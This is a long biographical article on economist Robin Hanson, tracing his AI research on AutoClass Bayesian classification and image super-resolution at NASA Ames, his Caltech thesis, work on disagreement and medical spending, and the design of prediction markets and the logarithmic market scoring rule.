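# Robin Hanson: from AI research at NASA Ames to economics at George Mason University

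## How did a physics student come to do AI research at Lockheed and NASA?

Robin Hanson, born in Illinois in 1959, is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He is known for his work on prediction markets and his writing on the far future of technology and civilisation. In a prediction market, people trade assets that pay off if a stated event happens, so an asset's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. He came to economics late, after two degrees in physics, one in the philosophy of science, and nine years of research on artificial intelligence. Most of the dates below come from the vita on his university website.

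- 1981: bachelor's degree in physics, University of California, Irvine
- 1984: master's degrees in physics and in philosophy of science, University of Chicago
- 1984–1989: research in machine learning, Lockheed Artificial Intelligence Center
- 1988–1991: consultant on hypertext publishing, Xanadu
- 1989–1993: research in Bayesian statistics, NASA Ames Research Center
- 1993–1997: doctoral study in social science, California Institute of Technology (his home page dates the degree to 1997, his vita to 1998)
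- 1997–1999: postdoctoral scholar in health policy, University of California, Berkeley
- 1999 to the present: economics at George Mason University, at first as assistant professor and now as associate professor
- until 2024: research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed that year

### From physics to Silicon Valley

At Irvine, Hanson moved back and forth between engineering and physics and found neither very hard. According to Wescott's (2016) magazine profile, *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?*, he stopped doing the homework and played with the equations instead, but still did well in the exams. In 1981 he went to Chicago for the two master's degrees.

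His results there were good, but he grew impatient. He had come to think that some of the big questions in physics already had answers. For example, he accepted the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics, on which all the alternative universes are real, and he puts its probability at 95 percent. The remaining work looked to him like refinement, and he preferred large questions that few people were working on. He was recalling this some thirty years later, and it matches the way he likes to describe himself. On his home page, he admits to being "tempted to leave a subject when I have mastered its major insights". He did later return to physics, and his vita includes papers on quantum probability and many worlds from 2003 and 2006, the second in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*.

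According to Wescott, Hanson moved to Silicon Valley because of two papers he read during his years in Chicago, one on hypertext publishing and the other on artificial intelligence. There he worked on AI at Lockheed and on hypertext in his free time.

Hanson's home page lists his AI projects for Lockheed and NASA together. His publications show that the last two, Bayesian classification and multi-image modelling, were NASA work, so the first four were presumably for Lockheed. Those four involved expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists; structural induction, which learns general descriptions of structured things from examples; the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors working in parallel; and an autonomous agent designed by a researcher named Vere.

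Xanadu was Ted Nelson's plan for a worldwide library of linked electronic documents. Volume 17 of the trade newsletter Seybold Report on Publishing Systems quotes his definition of hypertext as a document "not constrained by linear sequences". Nelson wanted every contributor to add documents to one shared pool, the "docuverse". An obvious difficulty was that a large pool becomes useless if the time needed to reach a document grows in step with the number of documents. Xanadu appealed to Hanson because a reader who came upon a claim would find the contrary evidence linked to it, and the best evidence would be hard to ignore.

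Hanson's earliest listed publication, *Toward Hypertext Publishing* (Hanson, 1988), considered a public hypertext of perhaps billions of writings, which would have to handle wide distribution of the database, royalties, freedom of speech and privacy all at once. It proposed a design called LinkText for others to criticise. His vita lists him as a consultant to Xanadu, while a student's profile of him, The Politic's *Robin Hanson, One [Futurist] to Rule Them All*, says he volunteered his spare time. Either way, Xanadu was a sideline to his AI job. While involved there, he helped to set up an early betting market inside a company, in 1990.

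### AutoClass before Hanson

In 1989 Hanson moved to NASA Ames, where he worked with Peter Cheeseman, a researcher at an institute on the same site. Cheeseman's field was Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior probability and updates it on evidence by the rules of probability. His best-known program, AutoClass, looks for groups in a table of unlabeled records. Denning (1989), in *Bayesian Learning*, dates its completion to 1987, two years before Hanson arrived.

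The main demonstration of AutoClass used 5,425 infrared sources that a satellite had recorded in 1983 and 1984, each with 94 measurements of brightness at different wavelengths. AutoClass took about 36 hours to process them. The second version of the program sorted them into 77 classes, which *Automatic classification of spectra from the Infrared Astronomical Satellite (IRAS)* groups into nine larger ones. Astronomers had treated 297 of the objects, all with strong signs of silicates, as one kind. AutoClass split them into a class of 171 and a class of 126, with peaks at slightly different wavelengths. The smaller class clustered around the plane of the galaxy. That is good evidence that the split was real, because the program had not used the objects' positions in the sky.

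Denning, who worked at the same institute as Cheeseman, also reports that in a simpler check, the program correctly found one class in random data from a single distribution.

Hanson was joining one side of an ongoing dispute in AI. Cheeseman had just debated 23 critics in a journal on whether inference should be based on logic or probability. The critics objected that Bayesian methods need too much computing, and that a prior probability is a subjective judgement made before any data are in.

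### How AutoClass finds classes

The mathematics is set out in *Bayesian Classification Theory* (1991), by Hanson, Stutz and Cheeseman. It starts from a mixture formula. If there are k classes, the probability of seeing a record x is

P(x) = α₁ P(x | class 1) + α₂ P(x | class 2) + … + αₖ P(x | class k)

Each α is a class weight, the chance that a random case comes from that class, and the weights add up to one. In the simplest version, each attribute has its own distribution within each class. This is a bell curve if the attribute is a measurement, or a table of probabilities if it is a category. P(x | class) is the product of these distributions over all the attributes.

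A record can belong partly to several classes. Its membership in class 1 is the share of P(x) that the first term contributes, α₁ P(x | class 1) divided by P(x), and its membership in each other class is calculated the same way.

1. Choose a number of classes and build each one around a randomly chosen pair of records.
2. Work out every record's membership in every class.
3. Re-estimate the classes, counting each record as a fraction of a case in each class according to its membership.
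4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree with each other, which typically takes 10 to 100 rounds.
5. Score the result, then start again from other random pairs and often another number of classes, and keep the best few.

The restarts matter because steps 2 to 4 only climb to the nearest peak, and there are usually an immense number of peaks.

For example, eight patients might fall into two classes, four with both fever and rash and four with neither. For a yes-or-no attribute, the program estimates the chance of a "yes" as (number of yeses + ½) / (number of cases + 1). Fever and rash therefore each have a chance of 4.5/5 = 0.9 in the first class and 0.5/5 = 0.1 in the second. For a patient with both symptoms, the first class contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 and the second 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the patient has a 98.8 percent chance of belonging to the first class. A ninth patient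 with fever but no rash would have an equal chance of belonging to either class.

How does the program know that there are two classes and not one, or five? More classes can always fit the data more closely, so closeness of fit cannot decide. AutoClass scores a classification by the probability of the data averaged over all the values that the unknown quantities might take, weighted by their prior probability. Every added quantity spreads the prior over more possibilities, most of which predict the data badly, and this pulls the average down unless the fit improves a good deal. For one yes-or-no attribute with y yeses and n noes the average is

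m(y, n) = Γ(y + ½) Γ(n + ½) / (π (y + n)!)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions.

If the records show only fever, the score is m(4, 4), about 0.00107, with one class and m(4, 0) × m(0, 4), about 0.0748, with two, which is seventy times higher. But the two-class score must also be multiplied by a factor for assigning patients to classes. That factor is 2 × m(4, 4), about 0.0021, where the 2 is there because swapping the names of the classes changes nothing. Since 70 × 0.0021 is 0.15, a single class is favoured by nearly seven to one. If the records also show rash, the factor of seventy applies twice and the assignment factor only once. The odds are then 70 × 70 × 0.0021, or about ten to one in favour of two classes, because the second class helps account for both attributes together. (These calculations treat membership as all or nothing and give one class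 and two classes equal prior odds.)

In theory, the prior should not depend on the data. Hanson and colleagues write that they "cheat" for measurements, because the program uses the data to set the prior's range. They also concede that there are almost certainly better classifications still to be found than the ones they report.

### What the 1991 papers added

AutoClass III, the version available in 1991, assumed that attributes are independent within a class and that all of them matter. AutoClass IV relaxed both assumptions. *Bayesian Classification with Correlation and Inheritance* (1991), a conference paper by Hanson, Stutz and Cheeseman, describes the new version, as does the longer theory report.

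Attributes within a class can be correlated. If tall people in a class tend to be heavy, a program that treats height and weight as independent can only approximate the pattern by adding extra classes. Letting every attribute vary with every other would fix this, but it would add so many parameters that the model would rarely score well enough to be chosen. AutoClass IV compromises by sorting the attributes of a class into blocks. Attributes vary together within a block and independently between blocks, and the prior gives each grouping a lower probability the more groupings like it are possible.

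Inheritance deals with attributes that are unrelated to the classes. If the eight patients also have four irrelevant yes-or-no traits, each evenly spread in both groups, the two-class model has to estimate each trait twice. Each trait multiplies that model's score by about 0.51, so all four reduce the odds for two classes from ten to one to about 0.7 to one, and the analysis no longer finds the disease. AutoClass IV arranges the classes as a tree in which lower classes inherit what the higher ones specify. The report's medical example puts a patient's favourite colour at the root, shared by everybody, "viral infections" near the root to predict fevers, and particular diseases at the leaves. The prior also includes a penalty for choosing which attributes to specify at which level.

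On an artificial data set with five attributes, the tree scored many orders of magnitude better than the three classes that AutoClass III had found. But the independently verified discoveries that both 1991 papers mention came from the simpler versions. The extension also could not mix measurements with categories in a block, and the team had "only begun to explore" how to search so large a space.

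Cheeseman and his earlier co-authors produced the infrared classes and the basic design. Hanson is credited on the extension and on the written theory, *Bayesian Classification Theory*, but even there the credit is hard to divide, since a NASA proceedings version of the same text, *AutoClass*, by Stutz, Cheeseman and Hanson, lists Stutz first. Debian, a free operating system, distributes *Bayesian Classification Theory* as the theory document for its AutoClass package.

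### Sharper pictures of Mars

The "multi-image modelling" on Hanson's list applied the same statistics to photographs. *Super-Resolved Surface Reconstruction From Multiple Images* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and colleagues, 1994), with Hanson as the last of five authors, examines how much detail one can recover from many coarse pictures of the same ground. An earlier version dates from February 1993, before he left NASA.

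They distinguish the pixels the camera recorded from "mixels", the squares of a finer grid that represents the ground. Suppose one pixel covers mixels 1 to 4 in a row and, in a second picture taken from a slightly different position, a pixel covers mixels 2 to 5. The difference between the two readings is the difference between mixel 5 and mixel 1, a detail smaller than either pixel. A second picture with exactly the same alignment would add nothing. With enough small shifts, the readings determine the whole fine grid.

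In the model, each pixel is a weighted sum of nearby mixels plus random error. Under the prior, each mixel is probably close to the average of its four neighbours. The prior smoothly fills in mixels that the pictures don't determine, but the data outweigh it where the pictures are informative. When the team checked the smoothness assumption against real images, it held well for Mars but less well for a satellite picture of Kansas, where a road can differ sharply from the field beside it.

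Building the fine grid requires knowing exactly how the pictures line up, which in turn requires the fine grid. The program therefore starts with one enlarged, smoothed picture, fits the others to it, combines them all into a first grid and improves that grid step by step. It can then refit the pictures to the improved grid, though in practice it never had to do this more than twice.

With 24 pictures of Mars from the Viking Orbiter spacecraft, the method improved resolution from 742 metres per pixel to 186 metres per mixel, four times finer in each direction. With 63 scans of a postage stamp, it went from 72 to 576 points per inch, eight times finer. Both gains fit a rule of thumb in *Subpixel Resolution From Multiple Images*, a short companion abstract by Cheeseman, Kanefsky and colleagues, that resolution grows roughly with the square root of the number of pictures (4.9 for 24 pictures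 and 7.9 for 63). The report doesn't establish whether the new detail on Mars was correct, because it has no sharper photograph of the same craters for comparison. Readers have to judge the quality by eye.

### Programmer, scientist or statistician?

Hanson has described these nine years in several ways. His vita lists "research in machine learning" at Lockheed and "research in Bayesian statistics" at NASA. He called himself a "Research Scientist in Artificial Intelligence" on a home page from the late 1990s. His current biography more modestly lists nine years of experience as "a research programmer".

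All of these are true of his NASA work. He used Bayesian statistics, his branch and the main 1991 conference were both devoted to AI, and the product was software. However, he does not seem to have been a NASA employee. The 1991 report lists him at Sterling Software and the 1994 report at Recom Technologies, both with an address at Ames, while Stutz is listed under NASA itself.

His work at Lockheed is harder to judge, because the AI section of his vita begins in 1991 and lists nothing from his five years there. His published record in the field is therefore almost entirely the work of a small team at Ames, and it is well cited. According to his vita, the conference paper on AutoClass had 350 citations in April 2022 and the paper on surface reconstruction had 334, more than any of his other work outside prediction markets.

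## Why did he leave AI for social science, and what did he study?

Hanson left AI because he cared more about a longtime hobby, inventing what he calls alternative institutions. These are new rules for how people decide things, share work or pay for services. His late-1990s home page lists designs for health care, law enforcement, elections, charity and the division of chores. He thought his best idea was "idea futures", an early form of prediction market. But he had no "contacts or credentials", and felt he was not getting very far.

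He seems to have considered the move for some time. He took the GRE, the usual admission test for American graduate schools, in 1991. In 1993, at 34, he quit his job and entered the doctoral program in social science at Caltech. He had two young children, and his wife wanted to stay at home with them. He described the decision to Wescott as a "heroic Hail Mary pass on my career".

From 1993 to 1995 Hanson worked at Caltech as a research assistant to the economists John Ledyard, his main adviser, and David Porter. They designed institutions and ran experiments for NASA and for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. This kind of work means writing rules for bidding, trading or voting, predicting how self-interested people will behave under them, and testing the prediction in a laboratory. One result was a 1996 paper with Porter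 and R. R. Wessen on using markets to manage the scientific return from planetary missions. Hanson came to think that economists' simple models did well in experiments but often missed the complexities of the real world.

### Bans, voters and group insurance

Sources give both 1997 and 1998 for Hanson's doctorate. He defended his thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, on 16 June 1997, and Caltech approved it on 11 July but formally awarded the degree in 1998 (Hanson, 1998). In the acknowledgements, he thanks his family for suffering through "an older student's return to low pay and prestige".

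Each puzzle is a case where common sense and simple theory conflict. One is why regulators ban bad products when they could attach a label saying "would have banned", which would give consumers the regulator's information and still let them choose for themselves. Hanson answers that consumers would not fully believe the label. A regulator slightly under an industry's influence has a reason to mislead them a little, and so does a well-meaning regulator if the market is not fully competitive. A seller with market power charges more than its costs, so too few people buy, and a regulator could help by making the product sound slightly better than it is. Consumers know this, and even small lies make them very sceptical. A well-meaning regulator therefore prefers to ban the worst products. But if the law ruled out bans, consumers would take warnings more seriously, and Hanson shows that in a wide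 class of cases all sides would do better on average. He suggests considering a constitutional rule against product bans, like the First Amendment's rule against banning media.

The puzzle about voters is why many people follow political news when one vote almost never decides a large election. Hanson argues that voters can inform themselves early, or subscribe to a news source, and that candidates who see this will adjust their positions to please them, so voters can benefit without casting the deciding vote. Voters can also gain from some ignorance. If they notice bad news more readily than good, candidates have less reason to keep shifting their positions, and that shifting is wasteful. This complicates the case for the voting pool, an alternative institution in which one member chosen at random casts everybody's votes. The chosen member has a strong reason to study the issues, but voters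 who gain from ignorance may not want to join. Hanson published the other three chapters in journals, but this one remained a working paper.

Hanson found a flaw in the usual argument that group insurance solves adverse selection, the tendency of people who expect to be ill to buy the most cover. Healthy people may respond by buying less cover than they want, just to show that they are healthy. This is signalling, or making a sacrifice to show others a quality. Group insurance is supposed to help because risks average out within a company, so companies differ less than individuals do. But in the standard model, every type of buyer chooses a different amount of cover, and the waste from signalling depends on the range of possible types, however rare the extremes are. A company could in principle consist entirely of sick people or entirely of healthy ones, so companies span as wide a range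 as individuals do.

Leaving some members out of the decision can help. Suppose a sick person costs $10,000 a year and a healthy one $2,000, with equal numbers of each in the population. The average cost per employee in a company of 100 could be anywhere between those figures. If a bare majority of 51 chooses the policy, the insurer learns only about those 51 and can assume that the other 49 cost the average $6,000. Its estimate must then lie between $3,960 and $8,040. If a random jury of 12 chooses for a company of 10,000, the estimate stays within $5 of $6,000, so the choice can signal almost nothing about the company's average cost. This assumes that employees' risks are independent.

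### Why do people keep disagreeing?

Hanson had written about disagreement before Caltech, in a 1991 workshop paper at an AI conference, and he returned to the subject for years after his thesis. His starting point was a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It shows that two ideal Bayesians cannot knowingly disagree if they have a common prior, meaning that they would believe the same things given the same information.

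An opinion can convey a lot about the evidence behind it. For example, two jurors both start with a 50 percent probability that the defendant is guilty. One has private evidence that favours guilt by four to one, so he says 80 percent. The other has independent evidence that favours innocence by nine to one, so she says 10 percent. Each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the stated probability, without hearing the evidence itself. Both then multiply odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 1 to 9, get 4 to 9, and agree on about 31 percent.

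In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Hanson and his fellow George Mason economist Tyler Cowen explain the general proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. John thinks the car is X years old and Mary thinks it is Y. Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

1. Collect all the possible worlds in which John and Mary have this shared knowledge of each other's estimates.
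2. John's information differs from one of these worlds to the next, but his estimate is X in every one. If he knew only that the real world was somewhere in the collection, he would therefore still estimate X.
3. By the same reasoning, Mary would still estimate Y.
4. In that situation they would have exactly the same information. With a common prior they must make the same estimate, so X equals Y.

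The theorem also holds under the weaker condition that John and Mary share the knowledge of which of them has the higher estimate. In a 2002 paper Hanson added that the path to agreement should be unpredictable. If Mary has just said three years, she should not be able to tell whether John's next answer will be higher or lower. Real people usually can tell. If John began at six years, his next answer will probably still be above three.

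After visiting Hanson's home page, the computer scientist Aaronson (2004) asked in a talk, *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, whether agreement could simply take too long. *Agreeing to disagree politically*, a later review of such results, says that Bayesians will very probably agree to within a margin ε after about 1/ε² messages, however much each of them knows. For a margin of ten percentage points, that is about 100 messages.

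The more serious difficulty is that nobody can do all the calculations of an ideal Bayesian. Hanson's thesis therefore lets the agents make any computing errors at all, and requires only that they understand some simple consequences of making them. He later called such agents "Bayesian wannabes". In outline, John's estimate is now the ideal Bayesian estimate plus an error. Averaged over the collection of worlds in step 1, the ideal part is the same for John and Mary, so

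X − Y = John's average error − Mary's average error

John and Mary would each correct their own average error if they knew of one, so each has to blame the other for the gap. They now disagree about who is biased. An average error is the same in every possible world, so nothing either of them saw of the car bears on it, and in principle they could settle the matter by calculation alone.

Hanson compares this to two agents, one who always uses 3.14 for pi and another who always uses 22/7, or about 3.1429, when each knows the other's method. Their values differ by about 0.003, but not because either has seen a fact about the world that the other hasn't. They need to compute more digits to resolve the difference.

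He concluded that disagreements come from computation or different priors, not from different information. A month before his defence, he announced a draft titled "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information" in an email to a mailing list, *Re: Opinions as Evidence* (Hanson, 1997). The journal version, *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), has a less bold title, phrased as a question.

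The argument depends on people having a common prior. Some theorists hold that rational people must share one, while others treat a prior as something like a taste, which can't be irrational. Hanson leans towards the first view. He asks why John should trust his own prior more than Mary's if he learns that a random process gave it to him and could as easily have given him hers.

Cowen and Hanson avoid having to settle this by asking which standards people apply to each other. People complain when others think too well of themselves, but they do it too. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. If everyone believes they reason better than others, there will always be disagreements. Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest, by which they mean that people break a rule they hold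 others to, usually without noticing. Their conclusion is tentative, and they do not measure how much disagreement self-flattery explains. Hanson is more forgiving in a later blog post, *We Agree On So Much*. He points out that one small mistake in an analysis can cause a large disagreement, and advises people to be lenient with themselves and others.

### Medicine as a way of showing care

From 1997 to 1999 Hanson was at Berkeley on a health policy fellowship from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity. He had already worked on health care in his hobby designs, and in 1994 he had published an article called "Buy Health, Not Health Care". At Berkeley he attended seminars on the American medical system, and he later taught health economics at George Mason.

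His main theory in this field is that people use medicine partly to show that they care about each other. He published it in 2008 in *Medical Hypotheses*, in an article his vita lists as edited rather than peer reviewed. He suggests that our ancestors proved their loyalty by looking after sick allies. If medicine serves that purpose, the amount spent matters more than whether the treatment works, and commonly recognised signs of quality matter more than private information about results. The spending can benefit each giver and still be a waste for society, because givers compete to look more caring than each other.

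Hanson meant the theory to explain a pattern that he thought most people refused to see. In *Cut Medicine in Half* (2007), the lead essay in a Cato Unbound online debate at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argued that large differences in medical spending usually go with no measurable difference in health. He concluded that the United States could halve its medical spending without much net harm to health, giving everybody the equivalent of an 8 percent pay rise. He would start by cutting subsidies and tax exemptions, but thought almost any method would do.

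His best evidence is the RAND health insurance experiment, which ran from 1974 to 1982 and cost about $50 million. Researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 non-elderly families in six cities to insurance plans for three to five years. The plans charged families anywhere from nothing to the full price of their medical care. People with cheap or free care used about 30 percent more, or $300 more per person each year. The researchers found no significant benefit in the general measures of health, though a few specific measures did differ.

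| Effect of free care | Significance level | Hanson's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better eyesight | 0.1 percent | Glasses are physics, not medicine |
| About 1.5 fewer days of normal activity a year | 1 percent | Time spent at appointments |
| Lower blood pressure | 3 percent | Chance |

Chance alone would produce a result at the 3 percent level 3 percent of the time. RAND had about 30 measures, so Hanson expected roughly one such result even if free care did nothing. If the measures were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 60 percent.

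He also cites studies of regional spending, including one of five million Medicare patients. In that study, an extra $1,000 of spending in the last six months of life was associated with anything from five more days of life to twenty fewer. But these studies only show correlations, and sicker patients may cost more in ways the researchers could not observe. The argument for going from 30 percent to half is even weaker. Hanson's reason is that America spends far more than other countries without obvious gains in health.

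### What did the other economists say?

All three economists who replied agreed that there was a great deal of waste. David Cutler of Harvard, in Cato Unbound's *Use a Scalpel, Not a Meat Cleaver* (2007), thought that savings could approach 50 percent. But he also asked readers whether they would accept $5,000 a year to get only the medical care of 1975, and he had met no more than a handful of people who would. Deaths after heart attacks had fallen by three-quarters since the 1950s. This is good evidence that new treatments as a whole are worth their cost, though it does not rule out large savings on other care.

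Dana Goldman of RAND stressed in Cato Unbound's *Half Right* (2007) that the experiment was old and many effective drugs had appeared since. He also took the blood pressure result more seriously, noting that when California's Medicaid program suddenly dropped some patients with high blood pressure, their condition got worse. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Alan Garber of Stanford used the antibiotic ampicillin to show how much benefits vary. The drug saves lives in meningitis but does nothing for a cold, so a crude cut could remove the wrong prescriptions.

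Hanson replied that they were like a monkey that can't get its fist out of a gourd because it won't let go of a nut. He argued that they were passing up immediate savings by holding out for a way to cut only the useless care. He complained that none of them would even join his call to repeat the RAND experiment. He also proposed that companies bid to become a person's health plan for life. The winner would pay all the person's medical bills, and the government would pay the company perhaps $100,000 for each year the person was healthy and $30,000 for each year in great pain.

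RAND found that patients who had to pay more were as likely to give up care that experts called appropriate as care they called inappropriate. Goldman saw this as a reason not to raise prices. Hanson replied that if a cut removes helpful and harmful medicine in equal amounts, health stays the same and the savings are real. But this is true only if the inappropriate care does harm. If it is merely useless, losing both kinds makes people less healthy, and RAND may have been too small to detect the decline.

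### *The Elephant in the Brain*

In January 2018 Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler published *The Elephant in the Brain*, which extends the argument about medicine to areas such as education, charity, religion and politics. They argue that people often act to impress others or to show loyalty, and hide these motives even from themselves. Cowen and Hanson had already argued that self-deception might be useful, since a salesman is more persuasive if he believes he likes his product for its features. Hanson sees the same behaviour in universities, and told Wescott that top journals favour difficult methods and hard-to-get data, which show off ability, more than real insight.

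Other explanations often fit the same facts as hidden motives. Garber had explained wasteful medicine more simply, by arguing that patients lack good information about what works and that insurance hides the price. Either theory would predict high spending with little visible gain. Signalling would have better support if patients ignored useful information about quality when they had it, as Hanson says they do.

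The book is milder about medicine than the 2007 essay. It describes modern medicine as "often very effective", and the only question it raises is whether spending $7,000 a year on it makes people healthier than spending $5,000.

### Were the experiments large enough?

The best objection to Hanson's evidence, made by the blogger Scott Alexander in 2024, is that the studies may lack the statistical power to detect a real effect. Free insurance can improve health only if people go to the doctor more, get more diagnoses, receive more treatment and respond to it, and the measurable effect shrinks at each step. Suppose one extra person in twenty starts taking a drug that lowers a measure of blood sugar by one point. The group's average falls by only 0.05 points, so a study that cannot detect changes below 0.1 will find no effect, even though the drug works.

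Alexander (2024) argues in *Response to Hanson On Health Care* that this happened in Oregon, where the state gave free insurance to poor people by lottery in 2008. The winners took more diabetes drugs, but the study was too small to show whether their diabetes improved. He notes that in RAND's case, doctors in the 1970s had no good drugs for some of the conditions the researchers measured, such as obesity. He also cites a follow-up paper on RAND's blood pressure result that found related effects less likely to be due to chance.

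One later study was large enough to measure an effect on deaths. The US government sent letters about a tax penalty to most of 4.5 million uninsured households, leaving out 0.6 million at random. Among people aged 45 to 64, mortality was about 0.06 percentage points lower in the group that got letters, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson objected that the significance level for five other age ranges was between 4 and 32 percent. He also calculated that, on the study's preferred estimate, full insurance would cut the death rate thirteenfold, an effect he said nobody could have missed. Jacob Goldin, one of the study's authors, replied in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care* that they had a principled reason for choosing the age range, because deaths are rarer among younger people and the letters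 had less effect on them.

Hanson granted that the experiments find no clear effects partly because of their limited size. He clarified that his claim was about marginal medicine, the extra care that some people get and others do not. He said its effect on health is typically small and worth little compared with its cost, but not zero. Alexander called this "a pretty reasonable position", not far from his own, though he still disagreed about the insurance studies.

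## What has he done as an economist at George Mason, and how has it been received?

Hanson started at George Mason in August 1999. He was not yet an associate professor, although his vita gives that rank for the whole period. He won tenure in 2005, and by 9 June of that year he was writing to friends, "Now that I have tenure". He has not been promoted since. The latest dissertation listed under his supervision on his George Mason University staff page, *Robin D Hanson*, is from 2025.

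Hanson thinks a political scandal helped him get tenure. In 2003, Democratic senators denounced a betting market he had helped design for the Pentagon. In a short autobiography, which the trade blog Midas Oracle reprinted as *Robin Hanson*, he says the row "tipped me over the tenure edge" because his colleagues liked it. In a later blog post, *Thank You GMU Econ!*, he calls his academic career a gamble and says he has used his tenure to do research that would be foolish for anyone still seeking tenure.

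In June 2005, Hanson asked by email what research he should do. He listed ten projects and scored the 56 replies (Hanson 2005). A book on disagreement ranked first, a book on prediction markets second, and a large set of real-money markets on some area of public policy third. He has published neither book. *The Age of Em* (2016) grew out of the fifth choice, the social effects of copying human brains into computers. *The Elephant in the Brain* includes much of the seventh, a book on medicine.

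### Idea futures

Hanson began writing about idea futures in 1988. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), a conference paper from his NASA years and the main early statement of the idea, argues that universities reward academics for telling a good story and pleasing insiders, and only weakly for being right. Hanson wanted scientists to bet on disputed questions. The odds would then serve as the expert consensus, and anyone who thought them wrong could make money by correcting them.

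One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who proposed continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists accepted the theory. With idea futures, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of one to four, which would have put the chance that he was right at 20 percent or more. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or risk money to lower it, rather than just ignore or ridicule him.

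The markets could also pay for research. In another example, a foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle, and spends millions subsidising a market on it, so it doesn't have to choose a researcher or a method. The market price implies a chance of about 5 percent that the mass is above a certain level. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment, finds that the chance is at most 0.1 percent, and quietly bets against a high mass when the price is 4 percent. It then publishes, waits for the price to fall to 0.7 percent, and sells its bets for a profit of $400,000.

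A practical difficulty is that the laboratory in this story would have to tie up more than $11 million to earn back a $300,000 experiment. Each bet against a high mass costs at least 96 cents and earns at most 3.3 cents when the price of a one-dollar claim falls from 4 cents to 0.7 cents, so the laboratory would need about 12 million such bets.

The journal *Social Epistemology* published *Could Gambling Save Science?* in 1995 with comments from other scholars. One commenter, Arthur Diamond, complained that it was unclear how a donor's money would reach researchers through the market. In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, Hanson (1995) answered by following an imaginary grant through three funding systems. The automated trader he designed a few years later made an exact answer possible.

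### The first markets

Hanson tried the idea at Xanadu, the hypertext company. In April 1989, just after two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar, he opened a market on whether "cold fusion" would produce useful power by the start of 1991. He recalls in *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* that 18 people took part, and that they could all see one another's stakes. A sheet of paper on the common-room wall acted as a mechanical trader, which lost money on average. The price slowly fell to 7 percent by May 1990.

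In the market that replaced it, traders bet on whether Xanadu would deliver its product before Deng Xiaoping, the Chinese leader, died. The manager, Marc Stiegler, wanted employees to think about the risk of delay. The price opened at around 70 percent. Xanadu lost its funding in 1992, and the product was still undelivered when Deng died in 1997. One market cannot show whether 70 percent was a bad estimate, but there were reasons to expect the price to be too optimistic. The active traders were all software developers, and because bets were public, the boss could see who bet against the product. Hanson has conceded that the lack of anonymity may have been a mistake.

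He long believed this was the first market a company had set up to learn from the prices. In *Hail Jeffrey Wernick*, he reports that he was wrong. Wernick, a businessman, told him that he had run a financial software firm this way from 1981. Employees and clients bet on how well each job candidate would do if hired, and on how much profit each new feature would bring if added. At the busiest times, 15 to 20 markets were open, most with $75,000 to $250,000 at stake. This account rests on Wernick's memory of events some forty years earlier. None of the people who saw the markets copied them elsewhere.

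The Foresight Exchange, which opened on the web in September 1994, brought the idea to the public. Hanson did not build it, though his biography calls him a principal architect. A discussion group of graduate students and technologists in Calgary found one of his articles and turned it into a game with play money. When the group won the $10,000 Golden Nica, an Austrian prize for digital art, in 1995, Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures* (1995) said the project began as "a glimmer in the eye of Robin Hanson" and credited the Calgary group with making it real. Hanson had not yet met most of its members. According to a newspaper report of the time, *A real marketplace of ideas*, more than 1,000 people registered in the first year to trade on some 200 questions.

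### A trader that always quotes a price

A market with few traders often has no useful price, because someone who wants to bet may find nobody to bet against. The sheet of paper at Xanadu was a crude solution to this problem. Hanson's lasting technical contribution, the market scoring rule, is a better one. It is an automated trader that always quotes a price and can lose only a limited amount.

The usual version is logarithmic. Suppose a question has n possible outcomes, and a share in an outcome pays $1 if that outcome happens. Let q₁ be the number of shares in outcome 1 that the automated trader has sold so far, and so on. It keeps track of the quantity

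C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

where b is a number that the sponsor chooses. Anyone who wants to buy shares pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

The prices always add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities.

For example, a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100 starts with no shares, both prices at 0.50, and C at 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. Ann buys 50 shares in "yes". C rises to 97.4, so she pays $28.1, and the price of "yes" goes up to 0.62. Then Bob, who thinks the probability is 0.80, buys "yes" until its price reaches 0.80.

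| | Shares in "yes" | Cost | Price afterwards | Result if "yes" | Result if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50.0 | $28.1 | 0.62 | +$21.9 | −$28.1 |
| Bob | 88.6 | $63.5 | 0.80 | +$25.1 | −$63.5 |
| Sponsor | | | | −$47.0 | +$91.6 |

Each trader's result depends only on how far he or she moved the price of the outcome that actually happens:

profit = b ln(price after / price before)

For Ann this is 100 × ln(0.62/0.50), or about 22. A trader therefore makes money by moving the price towards the truth and loses money by moving it away. Traders also expect to gain the most by moving the price to their own estimate of the probability. Bob, whose estimate is 0.80, expects to gain $7.4 if he moves the price there, but only $4.8 if he stops at 0.70 and $2.9 if he goes on to 0.90.

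If we add up all the traders' profits, the prices in between cancel out, so the sponsor's total loss is b ln(last price / first price) for the outcome that happens. The last price cannot be higher than 1, and with n equally priced outcomes the first price is 1/n, so the sponsor can lose at most b ln n. In the example that is $69.3. This answers Diamond's question, because the donor's money goes to whoever improved the estimate, in proportion to b.

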